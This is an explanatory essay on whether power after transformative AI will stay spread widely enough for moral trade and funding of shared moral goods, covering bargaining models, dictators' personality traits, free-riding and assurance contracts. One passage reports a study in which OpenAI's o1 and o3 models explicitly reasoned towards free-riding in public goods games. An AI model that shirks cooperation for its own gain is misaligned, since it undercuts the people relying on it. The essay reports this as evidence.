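# Whether power will stay divided enough after transformative AI for value systems to trade

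## The case for trade between value systems, and what it assumes about power

Value trade, also called moral trade, is an exchange in which parties with different moral views each give up something they value less to get something they value more. Some philosophers who study the long-term future think such trade offers the most realistic path to a very good outcome after transformative AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work that people now do. These philosophers expect people to keep disagreeing about morality and only a minority to reach the right view. That minority could still get most of what it wants by bargaining, but only if it controls something others want. Advanced AI may change who controls what, so this path depends on how widely power is still spread when the bargaining happens.

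### How value trade works

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) explained the idea with a story about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that work in poor countries, but he eats meat because he finds it a little more convenient and does not think that animals matter morally. Without either changing the other's moral views, they agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience. Victoria would not have given that much for the sake of the poor alone, but she is delighted with the deal because it roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

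Ord compares every possible deal with a default, which is what the parties would do without a deal. Each side accepts only deals it prefers to the default. Several deals may pass that test, and the choice among them depends on how the parties negotiate.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the idea to a cosmic scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a future in which most people hold common-sense moral views and want roughly a large, free and peaceful society of very happy people, without war or needless suffering. A smaller group consists of total utilitarians, who value a future by the sum of wellbeing in it, so another happy life always makes it better. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get a future very close to the best they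 could imagine.

The bargain works because the two groups value resources differently. The majority has satiable values, which a small share of all resources can almost fully satisfy. The utilitarians have linear values, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. MacAskill (2025) puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs. A utilitarian who concedes the Milky Way therefore loses about one part in 20 billion of the available resources, and the majority gives up galaxies it had little use for.

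Two groups with linear values have much less to offer each other, since each would like all the galaxies. They can still gain if one use of resources serves both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might found a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such overlaps will be common, because the best use of resources on any one linear view is probably very specific. They also expect linear values to spread. Once people are millions of times richer than today, their satiable wants will be met, and the wants that remain may be for ever more copies of themselves, or for galaxies as collector's items. They roughly guess that if 1 person in N is altruistic when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with linear preferences. This assumes that about a tenth of everyone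 will compete for the distant galaxies, most of them for non-moral reasons.

### Why so much rests on it

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the majority's utopia alone could still miss most of the achievable value, though many readers would be content with it and care little about what happens to the other galaxies. They define a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half that value. They argue that few futures would be mostly great unless somebody deliberately aimed for one.

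One of their reasons is that the value of a future may behave like a product of many factors, such as the size of the population, the treatment of digital minds and the kind of wellbeing people pursue. In MacAskill's toy model with five independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. A society could do well on four factors and still lose nearly all the value because of the fifth, for instance by owning vast numbers of conscious digital workers and treating them as software. The model illustrates the worry but doesn't prove it, because someone who thinks good factors can make up for bad ones would add the factors instead of multiplying them, and would find a good future much easier to reach.

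If the target is narrow, people could still reach it by agreeing on where it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of readers of their drafts expected this. These readers thought that even a world dictator, given good conditions, would work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. If they are right, the distribution of power hardly affects the outcome.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that they are probably wrong, whichever account of morality is true. Suppose there are objective moral facts. The correct view would then probably strike most people as alien, and they might refuse to learn it, or learn it and not care. Suppose there are none. People who start from different intuitions, and who reflect in different ways, then have little reason to end up in the same place. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences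 are best and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. (The phrase "correct values" does not presuppose objective facts. For someone who doubts that there are any, it means the values that person would endorse after ideal reflection.)

Trade requires much less agreement, because only a meaningful fraction of people, weighted by their power, need to find the correct values and spend most of their resources on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the lower end of "meaningful" at about one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. They think this combination of partial agreement and trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future.

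The arguments about convergence and trade also changed MacAskill's own estimate of the future's expected value, given survival. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he had put it at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. The arguments raised that figure to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. The percentage is an average over possible futures, measured against the best feasible one, not the probability of a great outcome. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill calls the estimate a best guess. He also adds what he describes as a big caveat, that his optimism about trade leaves aside the risk of futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale.

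A figure this low matters for priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2 per cent of that value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making the surviving futures as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), or 36 times as much. MacAskill does not conclude that work on survival should stop, since nobody knows how easily people today can improve the long-run future. But anyone who accepts numbers near these has a strong reason to care whether the conditions for trade will hold.

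### What trade requires

Trade can promote correct values only if someone who holds them is a power-holder, meaning a person or group that controls resources or force and can withhold them in a bargain. Chickens cannot bargain over factory farming, and designers could make digital minds that never complain, so such beings get only what power-holders who care about them can obtain for them through trade. According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a single power-holder with correct values could be enough if nearly everyone else has satiable values, though the chance that there is even one depends on how many people hold power.

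A party needs something it can withhold in order to bargain, as another of Ord's cases shows. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send both to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Ord points out that if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could still redirect $1,000 each, and his other $9,000 would go to gun control as before. The smaller gift limits the size of the deal. If Rebecca had no money to give, Christopher would have no reason to negotiate. The same is true of a majority that can take a minority's property. The minority would get nothing without an agreement, and it can expect little more from making one.

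People must also be allowed to trade for the things they want. Under majority rule, voters may ban an activity they do not care for, even if a minority values it above everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries make distributing these drugs a crime, although some people value them highly and the harm to society is arguably small. A similar ban on, say, creating certain kinds of minds could prevent the most valuable futures even if power were spread very widely.

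The parties must then keep their bargains. Victoria needs what Ord calls factual trust, that Paul really has stopped eating meat, and counterfactual trust, that he would not have stopped anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would do much to solve the problem of factual trust. Enforcement matters most for the people in the galaxy example who hold linear values. Utilitarians make poor trading partners without it because, as Ord notes, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to honour an unenforced deal if breaking it would not harm one's reputation.

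Contracts do little to help one side trust the other's claims about what it would have done without a deal. If the common-sense majority would have left the distant galaxies alone anyway, the utilitarians have paid for something they could have had for free, and the majority has an incentive to hide this. Threats could also destroy the gains from trade, if some groups demand payment not to create things that others abhor.

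### Three ways the premise can fail

The case for trade assumes that the right people will have something to bargain with. This assumption can fail if there are only a few power-holders, if there is only one, or if the important decisions come too early.

Suppose three governments and two companies end up in control of nearly everything. They can still trade, and each may gain a great deal. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the smaller the group, the less likely anyone in it is to hold the correct values. If no one does, no trade within the group will promote those values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that a small group may also be worse at funding things that everyone values a little.

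Rule by a single agency raises a different difficulty. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. One actor could establish a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the whole world if it chooses.

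Value systems could still trade under a singleton. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does, and a world republic that protected minorities might enforce their bargains better than rival states would. Trade ends if the singleton is a ruler from whom nobody can withhold anything, and the future then depends on what that ruler values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people who seize supreme power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument.

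Early decisions can undermine the case for trade even when thousands of people with different values hold power. The danger is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Suppose governments let whoever reaches a star system first keep it, and star systems turn out to be easy to defend. The owners could trade some of them later, but MacAskill observes that the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. If nobody has worked out the correct values by the time of that first division, nobody will claim star systems on behalf of those values, and people who discover them later may have nothing to offer in trade.

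Waiting is the obvious remedy, but it may make a bargain harder to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a bargain made today could satisfy many people with few resources, because most of what they want is satiable, whereas the same people might want galaxies once they are rich. People who do not yet know where reflection will lead them may also accept a fair procedure more readily than people who already know that it will go against them. An early agreement that divided resources but left their use open would avoid some of this conflict, if each party could keep its share until it had finished reflecting.

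## How many people must hold power for the correct values to be represented

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that trade needs at least one person in a million to hold the correct values. This minimum is weighted by power, so eight million people with a thousandth of the average power each would count for no more than 8,000 people of average power. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the correct values.

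### The chance that someone has the correct values

Suppose that N people hold equal shares of power, and that each has the same chance p of holding the correct values, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance p that any one person holds the correct values is one in a million, a sole ruler has only that chance of holding them. A group of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including someone who holds them, a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance, and a group of ten million almost certainly includes someone who does. A 95 per cent chance requires about 3/p people, which is three million if p is one in a million and 300 if p is one in a hundred.

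The formula and the table below follow from elementary probability and do not come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. The last two columns assume no trade and give the expected value of the future as a percentage of the highest value that all resources could produce, judged by the correct values. In the final column, value rises in proportion to the resources held by people with the correct values until they control a millionth of the total, and then stops rising.

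| Equal power-holders | Chance that at least one has the correct values | Expected value if those values are linear | Expected value if a millionth of resources satisfies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.0001% | 87% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | 0.0001% | 99.6% |

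### Why a better chance need not mean a better future

The column for linear values is constant. Adding power-holders makes it more likely that someone has the correct values, but it also shrinks each person's share, and the two effects cancel. The expected share of resources behind the correct values is p for any N, and only the variance, p(1 − p)/N, falls as N grows.

If a randomly chosen dictator controls the 20 billion galaxies within reach, the correct values have a one-in-a-million chance of getting all of them. If 8 billion people divide the galaxies equally, people with the correct values get 20,000, give or take a few hundred. The average is 20,000 galaxies in both cases, so someone with linear values who expects no trade has no reason to prefer equal division to a random dictator.

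If the correct values are satiable and a millionth of all resources is enough to satisfy them, the expected value rises from one millionth of the maximum under a random dictator to nearly all of it when all 8 billion people hold power. Resources beyond that millionth would add nothing, even under a dictator with the correct values.

Trade helps linear values, but less than one might hope. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess about altruists implies that only about a tenth of people would compete for the distant galaxies. If the other nine tenths trade away their claims for little in return, a one-in-a-million minority gets about ten millionths of the galaxies, or 200,000. A sole ruler has nobody to trade with, so the minority's average under a random dictator stays at 20,000. Spreading power then gives the minority ten times as many galaxies on average as choosing a dictator at random, but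 99.999 per cent of the galaxies still go to other uses.

For altruists to get half the galaxies on this guess, about one person in 20 would have to be an altruist, and all of them would have to agree on the correct view. The floor of one in a million is enough for satiable values, and much too low for linear ones unless hardly anyone else wants the galaxies. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's own verdict. They think that if society can prevent destructive threats, linear views are the ones for which trade would still probably fall short of a mostly-great future. (None of these figures counts moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons whoever pays for them.)

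### Power-holders who think alike

The formula assumes that power-holders' values are independent, but real power-holders may think alike. If ten million people form 1,000 equal blocs, and everyone in a bloc has the same values, the chance that someone has the correct values falls from near certainty to 0.1 per cent. The average share is still p, but the outcome is again more like a lottery.

MacAskill describes an extreme case in which Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Thousands of individuals would then hold office, all with the same values. In a milder case, without a tyrant, each generation might make the next conform to prevailing norms once people can choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they build.

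How much people agree now is a poor guide to how much they will agree later. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute part of today's agreement to social pressure and part to how little people have reflected on morality. They compare reflection to people walking in different directions from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If each person's views wander at random, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time. Long reflection would therefore bring power-holders closer to the independence the formula assumes, provided they do reflect and don't fix their views beforehand.

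### Rulers are not a random sample

Concentrating power can also lower the expected share of it held by people with the correct values, if rulers are less likely than others to hold those values. Suppose one person in 100 would come to hold them, but only one ruler in 1,000 would. Rule by one person then cuts the expected share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is worse for linear values too.

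There are reasons to expect such a gap. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people vary greatly in how kind they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). How someone gains power also matters, since a coup probably rewards different traits from an election.

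Dictators rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask other people to rate them. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 candidates in 81 elections. They classed 14 of the candidates as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump. On a scale from 0 to 4, the autocrats averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the other candidates 2.15. For narcissism, the averages were 3.39 and 2.77. The gap in psychopathy narrowed to half a point when the autocrats were compared with other right-wing candidates.

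These results point in the expected direction, but they address the question only indirectly. The study covered only politicians who stood in competitive elections, so it left out the leaders of China and North Korea, and it compared autocrats with other politicians rather than with the public. About six experts rated each candidate, using only two questions per trait, and the experts leaned slightly left.

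The wider literature has similar gaps. *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark personality traits in politicians. Half concerned the United States, and 80 per cent relied at least partly on ratings by third parties. Some of the studies covered dictators, and raters gave Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il high scores for sadistic personality disorder, but scores for three notorious men don't establish how common sadism is among dictators.

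A 2026 forum post, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues the opposite: whatever selects people for high office must mostly select for competence, which leaves little room for selecting evil. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what a person would want after becoming wiser and better informed.) But selecting for competence may also select for traits associated with evil. Smith and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Lilienfeld and colleagues, which used expert ratings of 42 American presidents and found that those with more "fearless dominance", a facet of psychopathy, scored better on persuading the public and handling crises. Competition for office could favour a trait like this because it is useful.

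Selection against the correct values is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Its importance also depends on how common those values are to begin with. If only one person in a million would ever hold them, then on linear views, excluding all of those people would reduce the achievable value by at most a millionth. The greater danger in that case is that rulers with the wrong values would do harm, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment, an example MacAskill gives.

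### Shares depend on what happens without a deal

Equal shares are also a simplification, because what people get from a bargain depends on what they could get without one. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of this, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have if talks failed. When both sides value resources linearly and can divide them freely, each gets its no-deal amount plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

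Suppose a majority and a minority are dividing 100 star systems, and both have linear values. If talks fail, they will fight a war that destroys 20 systems and leaves 70 to the majority and 10 to the minority. An agreement saves the 20, which they split evenly, so they settle on 80 and 20. If the majority had better weapons and could take everything while destroying only 10 systems, the no-deal amounts would be 90 and 0, and the settlement would be 95 and 5. If it could take all 100 without destroying any, the minority would get nothing, even though its members and values had not changed.

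The result changes if a single star system fully satisfies the majority. If war would leave both sides with nothing, the Nash solution gives one system to the majority and 99 to the minority, because further systems are worth nothing to the majority. But if the majority can take all 100 without losing anything, no offer can improve its position. It would lose nothing by sharing, but the minority has to rely on its generosity. The N in the formula should therefore count only people who can withhold something that others want.

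A minority's position may also improve with time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so their share of wealth could grow as long as others don't take their property. This growth helps only if the big decisions come late, and patient people can be wrong about morality like anyone else.

### Would a well-advised dictator get there anyway?

Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts trusted even a world dictator to find the correct values. They were in effect assuming that p, the chance that any one ruler holds those values, is high. If p were one half, a sole ruler would have only an even chance of holding them, but there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent rulers did.

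Wealth is one reason for this optimism. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves, y is spending on the good of others, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before. Past some point, all further wealth goes to y. Someone who owned galaxies would then spend nearly all their wealth on the good of others, even if they cared about others only a little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people with vast wealth will spend it on whichever desires take longest to satisfy, but these need not be altruistic. They also note that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn some $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, so they give away about 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Billionaires have far less wealth than someone who owned galaxies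 would. They also reinvest most of their income, and giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they actually spend.

Superintelligent advisers are another reason for optimism, but only if a ruler wants their advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to wanting a particular thing they believe is best than to wanting whatever turns out to be best. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but rarely ask whether it is mistaken. Similarly, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's.

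Even a willing ruler may not be able to follow the argument, because some conclusions might take millions of years of thought to appreciate. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. A zealot could also use new technology to make a favourite belief unshakeable before hearing any advice. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as traits that might survive such a reflection. Fanatics have ruled before, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800.

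A dictator would also lack the opposition that has often corrected moral mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit much of the progress against discrimination to its victims, who organised, protested and went on strike. Advisers can describe a grievance, but they cannot strike unless the ruler allows it. MacAskill expects a dictator with advanced AI could design subjects who endorse the regime, which would leave nobody with a grievance.

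*Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from the need to stay in power. A ruler who no longer feared rivals would still have friends, loved ones and a sense of beauty, and would probably want a world full of flourishing people. A ruler who hated particular enemies might torture them, but would have little reason to create trillions more people to torture. This is a more modest claim than convergence on the correct values, and the post allows that people may diverge radically as they reflect.

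Commenters on the post replied that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and that a selfish ruler might hoard most resources to prolong their own life and keep only a small court. Even if the post is right, it compares the future only with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. A future could be much better than either and still miss most of the achievable value, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about how narrow the target is. The post also says that broad representation still matters.

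Spreading power among more people makes it more likely that some of them are cruel. A commenter on the post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. On that guess, a randomly chosen dictator has a 1 per cent chance of being such a person, but a random group of 1,000 power-holders would include about ten, who could use their resources to threaten everyone else.

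MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate the effect of spending 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. The future loses only 2 percentage points of its value if good and bad things weigh equally, but it is worse than nothing if bad things weigh 100 times as much. Power-holders could try to outlaw such threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that a legal system able to prevent them reliably would be stable or acceptable to all sides.

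## Why shared moral goals need many power-holders who can coordinate

Bargaining over differences leaves a small minority with linear values only a small share of the galaxies, even if power is spread very widely. But people who disagree about most things may still share a weaker goal, such as a universe with more happy people in it. If enough of them put resources toward that goal together, each could gain far more than by trading over their differences. Forethought argued in February 2026 that such goals, called moral public goods, matter a great deal for whether the future goes well.

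Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to give, but only if assured that everyone else would. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A noble who gives a dollar alone provides only a dollar of relief, and no noble cares enough about the peasants to do that. But a dollar tax on every noble gives the peasants $1,000 while costing each noble only a dollar, so all the nobles may prefer it to no tax.

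### A million galaxy owners

Forethought's main example takes place after an intelligence explosion, when AI has sped up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. A million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with "consensium", Forethought's name for something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values both goods linearly, values their own copies a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and cares almost nothing about other people's copies.

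Suppose each owner values a galaxy full of their own copies at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. An owner acting alone chooses copies. If all the owners choose consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, which each owner values at 1,000, so they can all prefer this outcome without becoming less selfish.

Trade over differences can't produce gains like these when everyone has linear values. Suppose one galaxy owner cares only about pleasure and another only about freedom. Without a deal, each can get full value from their own galaxy. Even if a deal made both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, each owner would get only about twice as much. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and there probably isn't one. Shared goods avoid this problem because each new partner adds another galaxy of the same good.

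In this example, once a large enough group can act together, mildly altruistic people will spend as much on consensium as very altruistic ones, so the content of the shared goal matters more than how strongly anyone holds it.

### How many people it takes

Suppose people value private goods r times as much as shared goods, and n of them agree to switch from private to shared goods. Each gives up one unit of private goods and gets n units of shared goods, which are worth n/r units of private goods to them. They therefore benefit only if n is greater than r. If r is 1,000, a group of 900 galaxy owners should keep making copies, 1,001 would gain slightly by switching, and a million would get 1,000 times the value they gave up.

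Forethought also works through a fuller case with 10 billion people, total wealth of $100 trillion and a price of $1 for a unit of any good. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on basic needs and comforts, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on consensium. Three ways of dividing the wealth give very different results.

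| Who controls the wealth | Basics | Copies of oneself | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who do not coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

According to Forethought's notes, the dictator spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. Beyond $400, another dollar of basics would add less than 0.025 to utility, which is what a dollar of copies adds. Without coordination, people with $10,000 each do the same. With coordination, when one person spends a dollar on consensium, so does everyone else. Together they buy $10 billion worth, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of copies adds, so people stop buying copies and cut their spending on basics to $100. By the formula, each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

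People in this example value copies 5 billion times as much as consensium. If only 4 billion people held power, even perfect coordination would produce no consensium at all. Forethought chose the numbers for illustration, but it finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. Nobody knows what people will want once they own galaxies, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. A world run by five rulers would fall short of all of it. (Forethought applies the same model to distant civilisations, which might give even a dictator a reason to fund consensium.)

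### Free-riding

A large enough group can still fail to act. If one galaxy owner keeps making copies while the other 999,999 switch to consensium, that owner gets 1 from the copies and 999.999 from everyone else's consensium, for a total of 1,000.999. Joining in would give 1,000. Every owner has the same incentive, so without some way to bind them, they all make copies.

Providers of some public goods can charge for access. For example, harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, because ships that used the harbour benefited most from the light. But nobody can charge people for being glad that a distant civilisation is happy. Social pressure can make people contribute in small communities, but Forethought doubts that it works beyond hundreds or thousands of people.

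Advanced AI might seem to solve the problem by making agreements easy to reach. The Coase theorem holds that private bargains lead to efficient outcomes when property rights are clear and there are no transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that personal AI agents could bring those costs close to zero. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to bargain with a polluting factory.

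Some evidence for this comes from a game between two parties. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of AI agents cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent started with almost all its chips in one colour, so it often needed the other's help. The agents cooperated better when they could first negotiate contracts that the game would enforce than when they could only trade chips.

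Agreeing to provide public goods is harder in large groups. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, found that free contracting is efficient with two parties, but with more than two, people may stay out of a contract to benefit from what the others agree. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that hurt one another by automating. It argues that the main obstacle is each firm's incentives, which costless negotiation would not change.

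*Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2009) gives an example in which a person gains by staying out of a scheme to fund a public good. Two people have 3 and 4 units of wealth. The scheme charges them 2 and 3 units, in line with how much each values the good, and so provides 5 units of it. If the first person stays out, they keep all their wealth and still enjoy the 3 units that the second person buys, so their utility rises from 4.2 to 5.2. The second person would also gain by staying out if the first joined.

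Saijo and Yamato proved that no scheme in a broad class can always give everyone a reason to take part. Some public goods may still get funded, as in the example, where one person pays. But for the schemes they study most closely, cases where everyone would join become rarer as the group grows and eventually disappear. Forethought points out that the proof covers only certain one-shot schemes. Repeated rounds, in which people can see who paid before, might work better.

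### Contracts that depend on enough signatures

An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by binding people only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, one mistaken or stubborn person can block it. If only 90 per cent must sign, each person may hope the others will reach the threshold without them.

In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on consensium at one cent. They can each sign a contract to pay $1 if at least 900 people sign. If enough people sign, each signatory gets at least $9 of value for $1, but in the equilibrium Forethought calculates, this happens only about a third of the time.

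The contract is more likely to succeed when the gains are larger. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1 per cent of private spending, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, it almost always fails, even though each person would get $900 of value for $1. By the same equations, the million galaxy owners have roughly an 80 per cent chance, so voluntary contracts could work. This overstates their chances, because the model has another equilibrium in which nobody signs.

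Other schemes also have weaknesses. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small amount if too few people sign, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to let others pay when the contract succeeds. Quadratic funding requires someone to supply the money that matches people's donations.

Superintelligent AI could help by working out exactly who would accept a deal. An organiser could then offer a contract only to those people and require all of them to sign. But Forethought argues that this would create a new way to free-ride, because someone who expected such an offer could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would leave that person out, and others would provide what that person had originally wanted. If everyone did this, there would be no deal. An organiser might promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but then organisers and potential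 free-riders would race to commit first.

More capable negotiators may not be more cooperative either. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which AI models played public goods games and could pay to punish free-riders. Older models contributed at rates of 69 to 94 per cent, compared with 27 to 63 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which reason step by step before answering and explicitly reasoned towards free-riding. Those models are now out of date, and a laboratory game is weak evidence of how people's agents would handle galaxies.

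### Why Forethought favours taxation

Governments already solve this problem by taxing people. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can collect taxes for the shared goods people vote for. It opposes extreme fragmentation, whether among individuals with complete control of their own resources or among millions of independent polities that nobody can compel to contribute. In either case, there could be far more power-holders than the threshold requires and still no spending on consensium, as the middle row of the table shows.

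Governments can also free-ride on one another. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines that people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Countries acting separately might send 10 per cent of their redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to 50 per cent. A few governments might negotiate such a commitment, and Forethought considers a relatively small number of governments acceptable. Millions of governments would face the same free-rider problem that individuals do.

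Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, found that even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient outcome when people are free to stay out of an agreement, and they outlined a form of coercion that restores it. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest collective ownership of assets as another remedy. In space, this could mean that people jointly own distant galaxies and decide together how to use them.

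Taxation may make a minority pay for things it does not value while its own shared goals go unfunded. A government strong enough to tax every galaxy owner might also be strong enough to take their galaxies. Even Krier, who hopes bargaining will replace much state coercion, accepts that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Taxation therefore helps only if the taxpayers keep enough power to restrain the government.

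### When the argument fails

The case for spreading power depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a roughly fixed share of their budget on moral causes. Forethought notes that they rarely give a much larger share after learning that charities do far more good than they had thought. If future people behave the same way, making consensium cheaper will not make them spend more on it, and neither coordination nor the distribution of power will change the share it gets. Forethought thinks linear preferences are plausible for people with immense wealth, but people's behaviour today counts against its model.

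Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose 100 people split all resources equally, and each has utility √x + 0.1√g, where x is their private spending and g is total spending on shared goods. Forethought's equations imply that they put only 0.01 per cent of resources into shared goods if they do not coordinate. A dictator with the same preferences puts in about 1 per cent, because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than a hundred people's. If the hundred people coordinate, they put in 50 per cent.

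For some preferences, a dictator spends more on shared goods than a coordinated group does. Suppose 1,000 people have 2,000 units of resources between them. Each wants exactly one unit for private use and values shared goods too little to give it up, even if everyone else gave up theirs. Together they spend 1,000 units on private wants and 1,000 on shared goods, while a dictator would spend 1 unit on private wants and 1,999 on shared goods. In all the cases Forethought checked, coordination either increased shared spending or made no difference, so its case for coordination is stronger than its case for dispersion.

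People may also care less about shared goals than they appear to. A commenter on *Moral public goods* argued that if people wanted an end to poverty for its own sake, countries would try harder to coordinate on foreign aid. Perhaps they give mainly to feel or look like good people. The commenter later acknowledged having overlooked the World Bank and an international target for aid. But people who give only for the warm feeling, which is a private good, have no reason to welcome aid that others pay for.

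Even a popular shared goal may be worthless or harmful. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave vast regions of space as empty nature reserves. In such cases, Forethought would prefer that people spent the resources on themselves, but it doubts that these cases will dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. Coordination could also make a group easier to threaten, because an enemy could threaten to do something that every member hates.

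People may also choose a narrower goal than the one everybody shares. In another of Forethought's examples, a billion nationalists live among 10 billion people and value benefits to their nation 100 times as much as consensium. They gain ten times as much by coordinating with one another to benefit their nation as by joining everyone else to produce consensium. Humanity as a whole could make a similar choice by funding societies of happy humans when other kinds of minds might flourish more on the same resources. So wide coordination doesn't guarantee that resources will go to what is best according to the correct values.

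### Rules that block trade

A government that can make people pay for shared goods can also ban things that only a minority values, such as creating certain kinds of minds. A mildly disapproving majority can outvote a passionate minority, because votes do not record how much people care.

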